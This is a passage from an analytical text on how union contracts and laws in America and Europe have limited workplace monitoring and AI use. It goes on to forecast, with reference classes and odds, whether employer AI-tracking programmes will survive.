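Recent union contracts follow the pattern of the 1960s more than that of the clothing boards, since most set conditions on the use of AI and leave the employer to choose the system. Marciniak reviews the most prominent examples:

| Union | Members | Terms on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America, 2023 | Film and television writers | AI-generated text cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay, and nobody can require a writer to use AI. |
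| SAG-AFTRA, 2023 | Actors | Actors have rights to consent and payment when a producer uses a digital replica of them. |
| NewsGuild | Journalists | Some agreements protect union members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. |

The writers' clause removes one of the employer's main financial reasons for adopting AI, the chance to pay less for the same output. A studio may still use AI to develop scripts faster, but it cannot use AI-generated text as grounds for paying a writer less. Because the major studios bargain together and sign the same agreement, none can gain an edge over another by ignoring the clause. As in the Great Lakes iron-ore mines, the competitive threat comes from producers outside the agreement.

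A contract with a single employer has less of this protection, and unions often have to settle for weaker wording. In autumn 2026 more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto came close to striking after the university planned to save $20 million by not replacing people who left. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that AI became steadily more important in the talks over the summer. The staff won stronger job protection and a letter of intent on AI that recognises the need to protect employee data, use human judgement in reviewing employment decisions, offer training and monitor the effects on administrative work.

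The university did not promise to keep out any particular system, and a recognised need is harder to enforce than a ban. Feyisama Adara, who helped negotiate the agreement, called the letter "the first point on the board". Canadian employers have generally resisted firmer commitments, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for anyone to know its effects. That uncertainty also gives unions a reason to want an agreement before a system is in place.

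Contract clauses on monitoring are the closest parallel to the old disputes over time study. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) reports that American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. The institute published the report with the technology arm of the main American union federation, and the report argues for laws that would make organising easier, so the institute has reason to emphasise the victories. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed unionised workers about their experience of such clauses. Their answers are better evidence than the wording of contracts, since a clause that nobody enforces changes little. But a survey of only unionised workers cannot show how their employers would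 have used the software without a contract.

### Workers with no one to bargain for them

About one American employee in ten belongs to a union, and in private firms the share is closer to one in seventeen. Contracts also cover some nonmembers, but even if every private-sector contract in the country restricted AI monitoring, more than nine in ten private-sector employees would not be covered by those restrictions. Collective bargaining is more common in Europe, but Marciniak cites a Eurofound study that found agreements on AI in several sectors there and none in many others.

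Non-union employers sometimes match union terms to keep unions out, so bargaining can affect more workers than it covers. Joint control in the 1920s did not spread this way. Employers copied the form of worker representation in company schemes that enrolled two million people, but they kept the decisions for themselves. Employers today can easily set up a staff panel on AI or invite comments on a new monitoring system. Meta's concessions over keystroke tracking were similar, since the company alone decided how long a pause could last and who qualified for an exemption.

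## Laws on workplace monitoring and AI since the 1980s

For workers without a union contract, usually only a law can limit how their employers monitor them. Since 1980, legislators in America and Europe have passed some limits that lasted, weakened or repealed others, and rejected many more.

### How a law changes the employer's calculation

When a law covers every rival, they all lose the saving from a disputed practice at once. In the market-share formula used earlier, the cost advantage *a* falls to zero, so relative shares stay the same and no firm loses business for obeying. Customers may pay slightly more.

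This protection applies only in the state or country that passed the law. Suppose a call centre employs 200 agents who each cost $45,000 a year, and monitoring software would raise their output by 5 per cent. Handling the same calls in fewer hours would save about $430,000 a year. If moving to a state without the law costs $5,000 per agent in hiring and training, or $1 million in total, the move pays for itself in about two years and four months. A company choosing a site for a new call centre has no moving costs, so even a small saving is a reason to choose the state without the law. A warehouse that promises next-day delivery in Los Angeles, however, can't move to Ohio to avoid a California law.

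An employer may not need to move to influence a law. Legislators care about jobs, so a believable threat to put them elsewhere can be enough to change a vote.

### Telephone monitoring and lie detectors

West Virginia limited employers' monitoring of telephone calls in 1983 and repealed the limit in 1986, reportedly after an employer threatened to place jobs in another state. The reports are not proof that the threat caused the repeal, but the threat was credible because an employer can move telephone work without losing customers.

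A federal law would have closed that escape route within the United States. In the early 1990s Senator Paul Simon and Representative Pat Williams sponsored the Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act. The bill would have required employers to tell workers how they were monitored, and banned employers from watching them in bathrooms or changing rooms. The 1993 version also restricted random monitoring of long-serving staff. Employers' groups opposed the bill, and neither house passed it. In 2000 members of both parties proposed a much smaller bill that mainly required notice, which also failed.

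These failures show that employers remain opposed even without the competitive penalty. Many firms monitored calls to check service, train staff or protect themselves in disputes, and they wanted to continue regardless of what their rivals did.

A few years earlier, Congress had restricted a different kind of intrusion, the lie-detector test. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting these tests and from punishing people who refuse them. Workers can sue employers who violate the act, which originally set a maximum civil penalty of $10,000. Congress exempted government employers, some security firms and some drug companies. Other firms may still request a test when investigating a specific loss if they reasonably suspect the employee.

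By common estimates, Americans had been taking about two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which is still in force, ended routine polygraph screening by most private firms. But many employers kept screening for dishonesty by turning to written tests, which the act does not cover. Doubts about the polygraph's accuracy also made the ban easier for firms to accept.

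The act reversed the pattern of the 1915 riders, in which Congress barred the stopwatch in its own arsenals but left private factories alone. In 1988, Congress restricted private employers and let government agencies continue testing. Government employers can therefore keep using a practice that a legislature considers unacceptable in private workplaces.

Laws on lie detectors may also apply to AI software. Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors, and in 2024 a federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that the pharmacy chain CVS had violated it by using AI to assess video interviews. The case did not settle how far such laws apply to AI.

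### Fingerprints in Illinois and quotas in California

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, when few employers collected fingerprints or face scans. The act requires private companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting them, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. Many employers later installed fingerprint time clocks without following these steps, and their workers sued.

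In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every fingerprint scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion. The next year, state legislators amended the law so that a person could recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. The amendment reduced employers' potential damages but kept the consent requirement and the right to sue. The law has limited fingerprint collection but not prevented it, because employers can still make consent a condition of the job.

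California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, regulates a practice much closer to Taylor's timed tasks. Since January 2022, large warehouse employers have had to give workers a written description of each quota and the discipline they could face for missing it. Employers cannot punish a worker for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law. Workers can also ask for their own recent speed data.

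California's warehouse quota law lets employers keep measuring speed and setting quotas, but limits how they can use them. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon later passed similar laws. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses, and the company appealed. Amazon denied that it used fixed quotas and said it compared workers with their peers. Rules about quotas invite this dispute because employers can use software to keep pressure on workers without setting a fixed target.

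Companies also cannot easily move warehouse work out of California to avoid the rule, because fast delivery to shoppers there requires warehouses nearby. Their rivals in the state face the same rule.

### Limits in Europe and proposals in Britain

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans suppliers from selling systems for that purpose, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by buying the software from abroad.

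The European Commission reads the ban fairly narrowly. Its guidelines apply the ban to software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not to software that judges the mood of a written message. Fatigue does not count as an emotion. An employer may also analyse a customer's voice for emotion, but a call centre must keep the system from judging the agent on the same line.

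In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's requirements for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. These systems include much of the AI employers use to hire, assign and evaluate people. The proposal did not delay the ban on inferring emotions, which had already taken effect. The expensive general duties thus proved easier to reopen than the narrow ban.

A separate European directive on platform work, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who find jobs through an app. It bars platforms from processing data about these workers' emotional or psychological state and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. These limits cover people the platform treats as self-employed as well as its employees.

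France has used general data-protection law against warehouse tracking. In December 2023 its regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. The regulator objected to three indicators drawn from workers' scanners:

- The "stow machine gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the one before.
- The "idle time" indicator recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more.
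- A third measure recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed some data to run its warehouses and help workers in difficulty. But it found that keeping detailed data and indicators on every worker for 31 days was excessive, and that such precise measurement could make workers justify every short break. The decision distinguished using data to coordinate work from using it to score workers, as Hubbard's study of truck computers also suggested. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so the original fine shows how seriously the regulator took the tracking but is a poor guide to what such tracking finally costs a company.

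Britain was still consulting in autumn 2026. The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, the union federation's September response, quotes Labour's earlier promise that proposals for surveillance technology would be subject to negotiation "with a view to agreement". Where a workplace has no union, employers would negotiate with elected staff representatives. The response also cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70 per cent of whom had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. Members of one union are not a representative sample of British workers. The promised duty would give workers a say before a system is introduced, but employers would only have to seek agreement, whereas German works councils can veto monitoring equipment.

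### California's vetoed bill

California nearly enacted a much broader law in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) calls the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated automated decision systems. These are programs that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement.

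The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before using software for decisions about their jobs. Employers would also have had to keep a list of all such systems they used and tell job applicants if software would help decide who was hired. They could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone, or used customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees, so it would have applied to drivers and couriers who work through apps.

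Two weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom decided on SB 7, State Senator Choi asked him to veto it. In *Veto Request*, Choi (2025) objected that the bill covered low-risk software and firms of every size, and applied even when a person took part in a decision.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He thought the limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a new law. But he agreed that employers' unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, and he did not argue that competition made regulation futile.

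### The four laws signed in 2026

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed four narrower bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four, called them the first of their kind in the country.

**SB 947**, the successor to SB 7, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use the result if that person finds it inaccurate or cannot corroborate it. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data. Employers also may not use these systems to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for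 it.

California requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at sites with at least 75 workers. Under SB 951, when AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now also give the number of jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The state must also report on AI's effects on hiring by 1 January 2028. An employer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave does not have to give notice.

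AB 1331 bans employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms. Workers can generally leave tracking devices outside, although the employer may record when they enter and exit (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026).

AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) lists exceptions for safety and for some defence and aviation work.

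The penalties are modest, at $500 per violation under SB 947 and up to $500 under the two surveillance laws. The SB 947 penalty may still be enough to deter violations, because complying is cheap. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $75 an hour, skipping the check saves $150. An employer considering just the $500 penalty would gain by skipping the check only if the chance of paying was below 30 per cent. Damages and legal fees add to the risk.

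The same fine could be a weaker deterrent under AB 1883. In the earlier example, software that raised a call-centre agent's output by 5 per cent was worth about $2,100 a year per agent. The act does not define a violation. If a court counted one violation per agent, an employer with an effective emotion-tracking tool could pay the penalty and still gain, but not if the court counted each day separately. A court can also order an employer to stop, which would remove the gain.

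### What legislators dropped after the veto

Before the new bill reached the Assembly, McNerney removed some of the provisions Newsom had criticised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis, lists the advance notice, the notice to applicants and the limit on customer ratings among the omissions. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that more provisions were removed over the summer.

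| Provision | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | 30 days | None | None |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned where it concerns their legal rights | Banned for any employment decision | Banned only when used to punish them for exercising legal rights |
| Check on discipline or dismissal | Human review of the result and any other relevant information | Independent investigation by a person | Human corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
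| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the data |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The change to the human check could matter most. If a scanner wrongly records that someone stopped work, a manager who looks only at the scanner's records may confirm the mistake. The signed law lets managers rely on those records alone, though a careful employer could interview witnesses or examine the person's work.

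The signed law is stronger than SB 7 in three respects. It forbids employers from using a result they cannot corroborate, whereas SB 7 only required a person to review it. It exempts federal work only in aircraft, defence, space and national security, while SB 7 exempted employers' compliance with any federal contract. Once someone shows that a system played a part in a dismissal, the employer must prove that it followed the law or did not rely primarily on the system, which SB 7 did not require.

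The three other bills shrank too:

- **Layoffs.** In March SB 951 required 90 days' notice of job losses caused by technology and barred employers from dismissing the affected workers during that time, according to the California Senate's *SB 951* (2026). It also covered employers that stopped hiring because of AI. A later version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 951*, gave displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs with the employer. None of these duties survived.
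- **Private spaces.** The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* lists locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias alongside bathrooms. Only bathrooms remained.
- **Body and face recognition.** In May AB 1883 still limited facial recognition and banned drawing conclusions from the way a person walks, as the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) records. The signed law does neither. A 2025 predecessor, AB 1221, would also have required written notice of monitoring and restricted the sale of workers' data, according to LegiPlex.

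Legislators also amended SB 947 to remove workers' right to bring their own lawsuits. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that they struck a similar right from AB 1883 in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Enforcement will depend mainly on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who have many other laws to enforce.

### Who opposed the California bills

The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet led the opposition to SB 947, joined by hospitals, grocers, farmers, restaurants, cities, counties, Uber and Lyft. The coalition warned of compliance costs and lawsuits even for small employers, and complained that the new bill had undone many amendments made to SB 7. Because the coalition said it understood the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of software, the narrow rule on dismissals was easier to pass than a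 general rule on software.

Uber and Lyft clearly had an interest in removing independent contractors from AB 1883, but their opposition does not prove that they caused the change. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, local governments feared that a court might treat door badges, GPS trackers or messaging software as illegal surveillance. Businesses pointed out that security cameras cannot shut off automatically during a strike. Legislators answered these practical objections to the drafting by banning a few uses without banning the devices themselves.

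The unions still wanted the remaining ban in AB 1883 because of tools like those cited in their evidence. One was software that checked whether call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive, and that reported to supervisors which agents it had corrected most often. Few employers need such a tool to operate, whereas almost every large employer uses cameras and badges.

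Lansing reports that the California coalition behind the study of monitoring software welcomed the four laws but considered them incomplete. The coalition still wants employers to tell workers when they use such software and to let workers correct their data. Newsom's veto had blocked this kind of transparency.

California went further with some of the jobs it funds. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, Newsom signed a law earlier in September prohibiting the state university system from replacing faculty with AI, and another requiring public-school employees and contractors to be people. As with the arsenals, the state was limiting its own institutions, and no private rival could take their business by ignoring the rule.

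### Why some limits lasted

The American and European measures differ in what they restricted and in how easily employers could avoid them.

| Measure | Main limit | How employers could avoid it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, 1983 | Telephone monitoring | Place the work in another state | Repealed in 1986 |
| Federal polygraph act, 1988 | Most private lie-detector tests | Use written honesty tests | In force |
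| Federal monitoring bills, early 1990s | Many kinds of monitoring | Few ways within the country | Never passed |
| Illinois, 2008 | Collecting biometrics without consent | Obtain consent | In force, with lower damages since 2024 |
| California AB 701, 2021 | Undisclosed or unsafe warehouse quotas | Avoid formal quotas | In force |
| EU ban, 2025 | AI that infers workers' emotions | Use text or other methods | In force |
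| California SB 7, 2025 | Many automated decisions | Move some office work elsewhere | Vetoed |
| California's four laws, 2026 | Selected uses and notices | Change the method or rely less on software | Signed |

How many businesses a bill affects explains whether it passes better than the risk of losing jobs to other places does. The federal monitoring bills covered the whole country, so employers could not have avoided them by moving to another state, but the bills still failed because they affected almost every large employer. The polygraph act also covered the whole country, but it passed because most firms could do without the test and exemptions satisfied some of those that wanted it most. The risk of losing jobs matters more after a state has passed a law, when companies can compare its rules with those in neighboring states. This is plausible, but West Virginia is the only repeal in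 the table, so there is little evidence of how often it happens.

Limits on a practice were also easier to pass when few employers used it, as with fingerprints in Illinois in 2008 and neural data in California in 2026. Many Illinois firms later adopted fingerprint technology, ignored the law, and found that workers could sue them. This gives business groups a strong reason to fight private lawsuits now.

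Simple notice requirements can survive when they cost employers little. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about some electronic monitoring, and companies can usually comply with a standard form. SB 7 required more detailed notices about each system. A federal notice bill failed in 2000, so low cost does not guarantee passage, but the state laws weaken the claim that employers can always defeat disclosure requirements.

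The surviving laws mostly restricted employers only slightly, leaving firms free to assign tasks by software, compare workers and record most of what they do. None of these laws stopped a practice with a large, proven saving, as supporters of the inevitability claim can fairly point out. The laws still helped workers, since someone who cannot be fired for missing a quota they were never told about is better off, even if their employer keeps tracking them with a scanner.

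Counting the rows would give a poor estimate of how often laws succeed, because the table omits many bills that died in committee and several of the successes started as much larger proposals.

### Other states and the threat of federal override

Other American states have mostly regulated particular stages of employment. According to HRKatha, Illinois limits the use of AI to analyse video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition. Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 on AI in hiring and other important decisions, but in 2025 its legislators postponed its start date.

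Congress has not set a national standard. The federal No Robot Bosses Act of 2023 would have required human oversight of automated employment decisions. Mondaq's *Robo Boss Rejection* describes limits in the federal bill similar to those in SB 7 and notes that the federal bill had not become law. A national law would make it harder for employers to avoid the rule by moving jobs between states, though they could still move work abroad.

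Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Under his order, the proposal should leave states free to regulate their own governments' use of AI. A federal law on those terms would threaten state rules for private employers more than rules for a state's own workforce.

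When Newsom signed the California laws, he criticised Trump for failing to secure comprehensive federal regulation, as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary agreement under which technology companies would police their own AI development. This agreement does not bind the employers who buy their software.

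The four California laws leave local governments some room to go further, and Lansing reports that the coalition is working on local rules in four regions of the state. A city rule has the same weakness as West Virginia's, because an office can move a few miles to escape it. Moving is much harder for hotels, hospitals and warehouses that serve the city.

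## Turning the history into a forecast about AI

The strikes, agreements and laws of the past century had such varied outcomes that a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any view of workplace AI. A forecaster who expects workers to win can cite the Watertown Arsenal, where Congress banned the stopwatch, and one who expects them to lose can cite the Great Lakes iron mines, where cheap Brazilian ore ended work rules that had lasted for decades. Neither example shows how often disputes end that way.

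### Reference classes and structured analogies

One remedy is to start from a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes supply the starting probability. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes a small team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a course for Israeli high schools. The team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of such work how similar projects had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

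Often nobody has counted the similar cases. For such disputes, Green and Armstrong (2007) published a procedure they call structured analogies:

1. An organiser writes a short, accurate description of the dispute and, if possible, lists its possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
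4. The expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The organiser applies a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar.

Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a strike threat by professional athletes. Experts using unaided judgement chose the right outcome 32 per cent of the time, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. Structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. In 22 forecasts, experts contradicted the cases they had just listed. Only 25 per cent of those forecasts were right, while the fixed rule would have got 45 per cent right.

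Experts who supplied two or more cases forecast correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who supplied only one. Some of this gap may exist because experts who could recall several cases were better informed to begin with. The sample of eight conflicts is also small, the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and unaided judgement did better in the nurses' dispute.

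Relying on one case is still risky. Green and Armstrong suspect that people look for a case that supports their forecast and then stop. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the closest comparison when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

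The table below applies the procedure to a large, non-union American employer that introduces compulsory AI tracking. The ratings are judgements, and other people would choose different ones.

| Past case | Similarity | What happened to the intrusive part | Main difference from AI tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scanners in American warehouses | 7 | Kept, with some legal limits | The scanners also help run the warehouse |
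| Factories that Taylor's associates reorganised | 6 | Never started in one-third | Installation took years |
| Joseph & Feiss, 1909 | 5 | Kept after a month's strike | The dispute was about pay, fines and rules |
| American car and tyre makers, 1930s | 4 | Cut back after protests | Unions were growing quickly |
| Watertown Arsenal, 1911–15 | 3 | Dropped | Congress paid for the plant |

Under the rule, a forecaster would predict that Amazon's tracking will survive. Someone who knew only about Watertown would have predicted the opposite. But the rule does not give a probability, and among the cases in the table, only Taylor's associates' factories have a count from which to estimate one.

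Counting can mislead when the cases are very different. When Green and Armstrong pooled every expert's cases, their forecasts were right only about 40 per cent of the time, less often than when they relied on each expert's closest case. This is much less of a problem with the factories, because one small circle of consultants reorganised them all and a historian later examined the surviving records.

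### Will the tracking still run two years later?

Suppose an employer with more than 1,000 staff announces that it will use AI to track them, or track them to train AI. Two years later, will it still be running the programme as announced? The programme counts as running as announced if the employer collects the same kinds of data from the same groups of staff and has given them no new right to refuse.

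Controversy kept time study from ever starting in one-third of the factories that Taylor's associates reorganised, or about 53 of 160. These factories are a reasonable starting point because their owners had already committed themselves by hiring a consultant, much as an employer does by making an announcement. If the factories were a random sample from a larger group, the standard error of the one-third figure would be:

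√(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 160) ≈ 0.037

The sampling error is therefore about four percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 26 to 41 per cent. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether intrusive AI belongs in the same class as time study. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it does, and that otherwise only one employer in ten would drop the intrusive part, the estimate falls from 33 to 22 per cent, a change three times as large as the sampling error. A record of what happened to AI tracking programmes could settle the question, which further research on Taylor's factories could not do.

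Odds make it easier to adjust the starting figure for a particular workplace. A probability of one-third is the same as odds of 1:2 that the employer drops the intrusive part. To allow for a condition such as a works council, multiply the odds by a factor:

new odds = starting odds × factor

Each factor is how many times more common a condition is among employers that drop the intrusive part than among those that keep it. Nobody has measured these factors for AI tracking, so the ones below are judgements.

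| Workplace | Factor | Odds that the intrusive part goes | Probability that it goes | Highest probability that the programme runs as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 1:2 | 33% | 67% |
| Strong works council | 2 | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| Non-union workplace | ½ | 1:4 | 20% | 80% |

The last column is an upper limit because an employer can keep the tracking but change its terms. This matters most in workplaces with a works council. If two-thirds of the surviving programmes there ran on negotiated terms, only about 17 per cent of all the programmes would run as first announced.

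A German works council can refuse consent to monitoring equipment, which might justify a factor above 2. With a factor of 4, the probability that the intrusive part is dropped would rise to 67 per cent. But employers who expect a refusal may never announce a programme, and others may negotiate before announcing one. The programmes that are announced are therefore the ones most likely to survive, which is a reason to keep the factor modest.

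The lack of a union does not by itself justify halving the odds for non-union workplaces. Most of Taylor's workers had no union contract either, so the starting figure already reflects this. The halving has to be justified by the ways in which AI tracking is harder to resist than a stopwatch. A forecaster who thinks those differences are unimportant should leave the estimate for a non-union workplace at 33 per cent.

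If one workplace in seventeen were unionised, in line with private-sector union membership in America, and those workplaces dropped the intrusive part half the time, these figures would give a private-sector average of about 22 per cent. Using these factors therefore means predicting that employers will drop AI tracking less often than they dropped time study.

The two-year limit could also lower the estimate. If factories gave up time study at a steady rate over three and a half years, about as long as Taylor allowed for a reorganisation, only about 21 per cent would have given it up within two years. The worked example does not make this reduction because software is introduced faster and disputes over it start sooner. Meta, for example, halted its tracking about two months after announcing it.

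Meta's case should change the estimate only a little. A forecaster can limit its influence by deciding how many modern cases the historical record is worth. If the record counts as nine cases, three of which dropped the intrusive part, adding Meta as a tenth that dropped it raises the rate from 33 to 40 per cent. But Meta's case became well known partly because the programme went wrong, while programmes that run quietly attract little attention, so it could be counted as half a case, which gives 37 per cent. Even that may be too much, since Meta could restart the tracking before the two years are up.

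### Conditions that shift the odds

Six conditions from the historical record help to show when a forecaster should move away from the starting figure.

| Condition | Tracking more likely to survive | Tracking more likely to go |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | It cuts unit cost by 10 per cent or more | It saves a per cent or two |
| Movable jobs | The employer can send the work elsewhere | The work has to stay near customers |
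| Union or works council | Staff have no independent representatives | The employer needs a union's or council's agreement |
| Law | Rivals elsewhere are free to use the practice | A law restricts every rival |
| Dependence on workers' cooperation | The employer gets what it needs whatever workers do | Workers can spoil the data or hold back output |
| Labour market | Replacements are easy to find | Staff are scarce and can leave |

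A forecaster should first estimate how much a firm gains by adopting the AI, because the size of that gain determines how quickly rivals can hurt a firm that refuses it. Monitoring alone usually brings a small gain, but if a supplier sells it only bundled with automation, the forecaster should use the gain from the whole product.

Which way a condition pushes the forecast can also depend on why the employer tracks workers. Workers' cooperation matters a great deal to a company that needs natural examples of office work to train an AI model, and much less to a warehouse that uses scanner records to discipline slow workers.

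Multiplying several factors together can overstate a probability, because the conditions behind them often occur together. Three factors of 2 turn odds of 1:2 into 4:1, or 80 per cent. But a union is usually stronger when staff are scarce, and employers may negotiate more readily when they cannot move the work. If the three conditions nearly always appear together, they count as roughly one factor of 2, and the probability is closer to 50 per cent.

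For a unionised American hospital that is short of nurses, a forecaster might use a factor of 2 for the union and only 1.5 for the shortage, because the shortage already explains some of the union's strength. The odds become 3:2, or a 60 per cent chance that the intrusive part is removed. For a non-union call centre that could move to another state, the 20 per cent estimate is a better starting point, and the ease of moving might justify a lower one.

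The record of Taylor's factories is of little use for forecasting when a law bans the exact practice. The European Union, for example, generally prohibits employers from using software to read their staff's emotions from their faces. If an employer there announced such software, the forecast would depend on enforcement and on whether the employer could claim an exception.

### How AI differs from the stopwatch

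Taylor's observers usually stood beside the workers they timed, but software can record people for months without any visible sign. Workers cannot object to monitoring they do not know about, so early resistance is less likely.

Storing so much data creates a danger that paper time studies did not. *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists keystrokes, conversations and performance metrics among the data exposed to Meta's staff. Meta paused the programme, although a spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that the company had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data. A single technical fault can therefore halt tracking across a whole company, at least for a while.

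Software is also much cheaper to install than Taylor's system. Nelson writes that earlier investment in machinery limited what industrial engineers could change, and that ideal conditions would have required a new plant. Tracking software runs on computers that staff already have, so an employer can justify it with a smaller gain but also loses less by giving it up. Outcomes may change more often, since an employer that removes a program under pressure can reinstall it when the pressure fades.

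Taylor needed his workers to stay and follow the new instructions. AI may eventually do some of their work, and people who are easier to replace have less power to object. This difference is important, but objectors won't necessarily lose. Schneider and Vipond point to the docks, where shipping containers threatened longshoremen's jobs by the 1970s, but strong unions in some countries resisted layoffs for decades. Those unions existed before the threat arrived, and most private-sector American workers don't have one.

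Union coverage today is closer to what it was in Taylor's time than to the higher levels of the 1930s and 1940s, when unions grew quickly. A forecaster who expects another surge in union membership should raise the odds for the years of the surge, but not for a programme whose first two years end before it begins.

AI also changes faster than the machinery of Taylor's day, so a contract or forecast that names a particular product can soon be out of date. Describing what the software does, such as recording keystrokes or scoring calls, is safer. But workplaces do not always change as quickly as technology improves. Schneider and Vipond note that sailing ships stayed in use long into the age of steam, and that water power remained a major source of energy for American factories until the end of the nineteenth century. In *Don't believe the hype*, Weatherburn (2017) found that digital technology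 and resistance to it had both been present in British warehouses and supermarkets, hospitality, taxis and care work for much longer than many commentators realised.

Privacy law is the main change since Taylor's time that helps objectors. Taylor's planners could keep detailed records on each worker without oversight from a data-protection regulator. Gadget Review's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program After Internal Data Leak* reports that privacy advocates have warned Meta's tracking would probably conflict with European data-protection law if the company extended it to staff there. Meta recorded only employees based in the United States. The law may have limited the programme from the start, although Meta could have had other reasons for excluding other staff.

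For a non-union American workplace, most of these differences favour the employer, which justifies the factor of one-half. In Europe, privacy law offsets much of the employer's advantage, so the starting figure of one-third needs less reduction, even where there is no strong works council.

### Published forecasts of AI use and regulation

The best-known recent forecasts cover how much people will use AI at work and whether governments will regulate it, but not how often employers will keep intrusive systems that their staff oppose.

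*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. The panel's figures for earlier years were 4 per cent in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2027, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small play-money prediction market. On these figures, the share would double between 2025 and 2027 and then grow by about 31 per cent a year until 2030.

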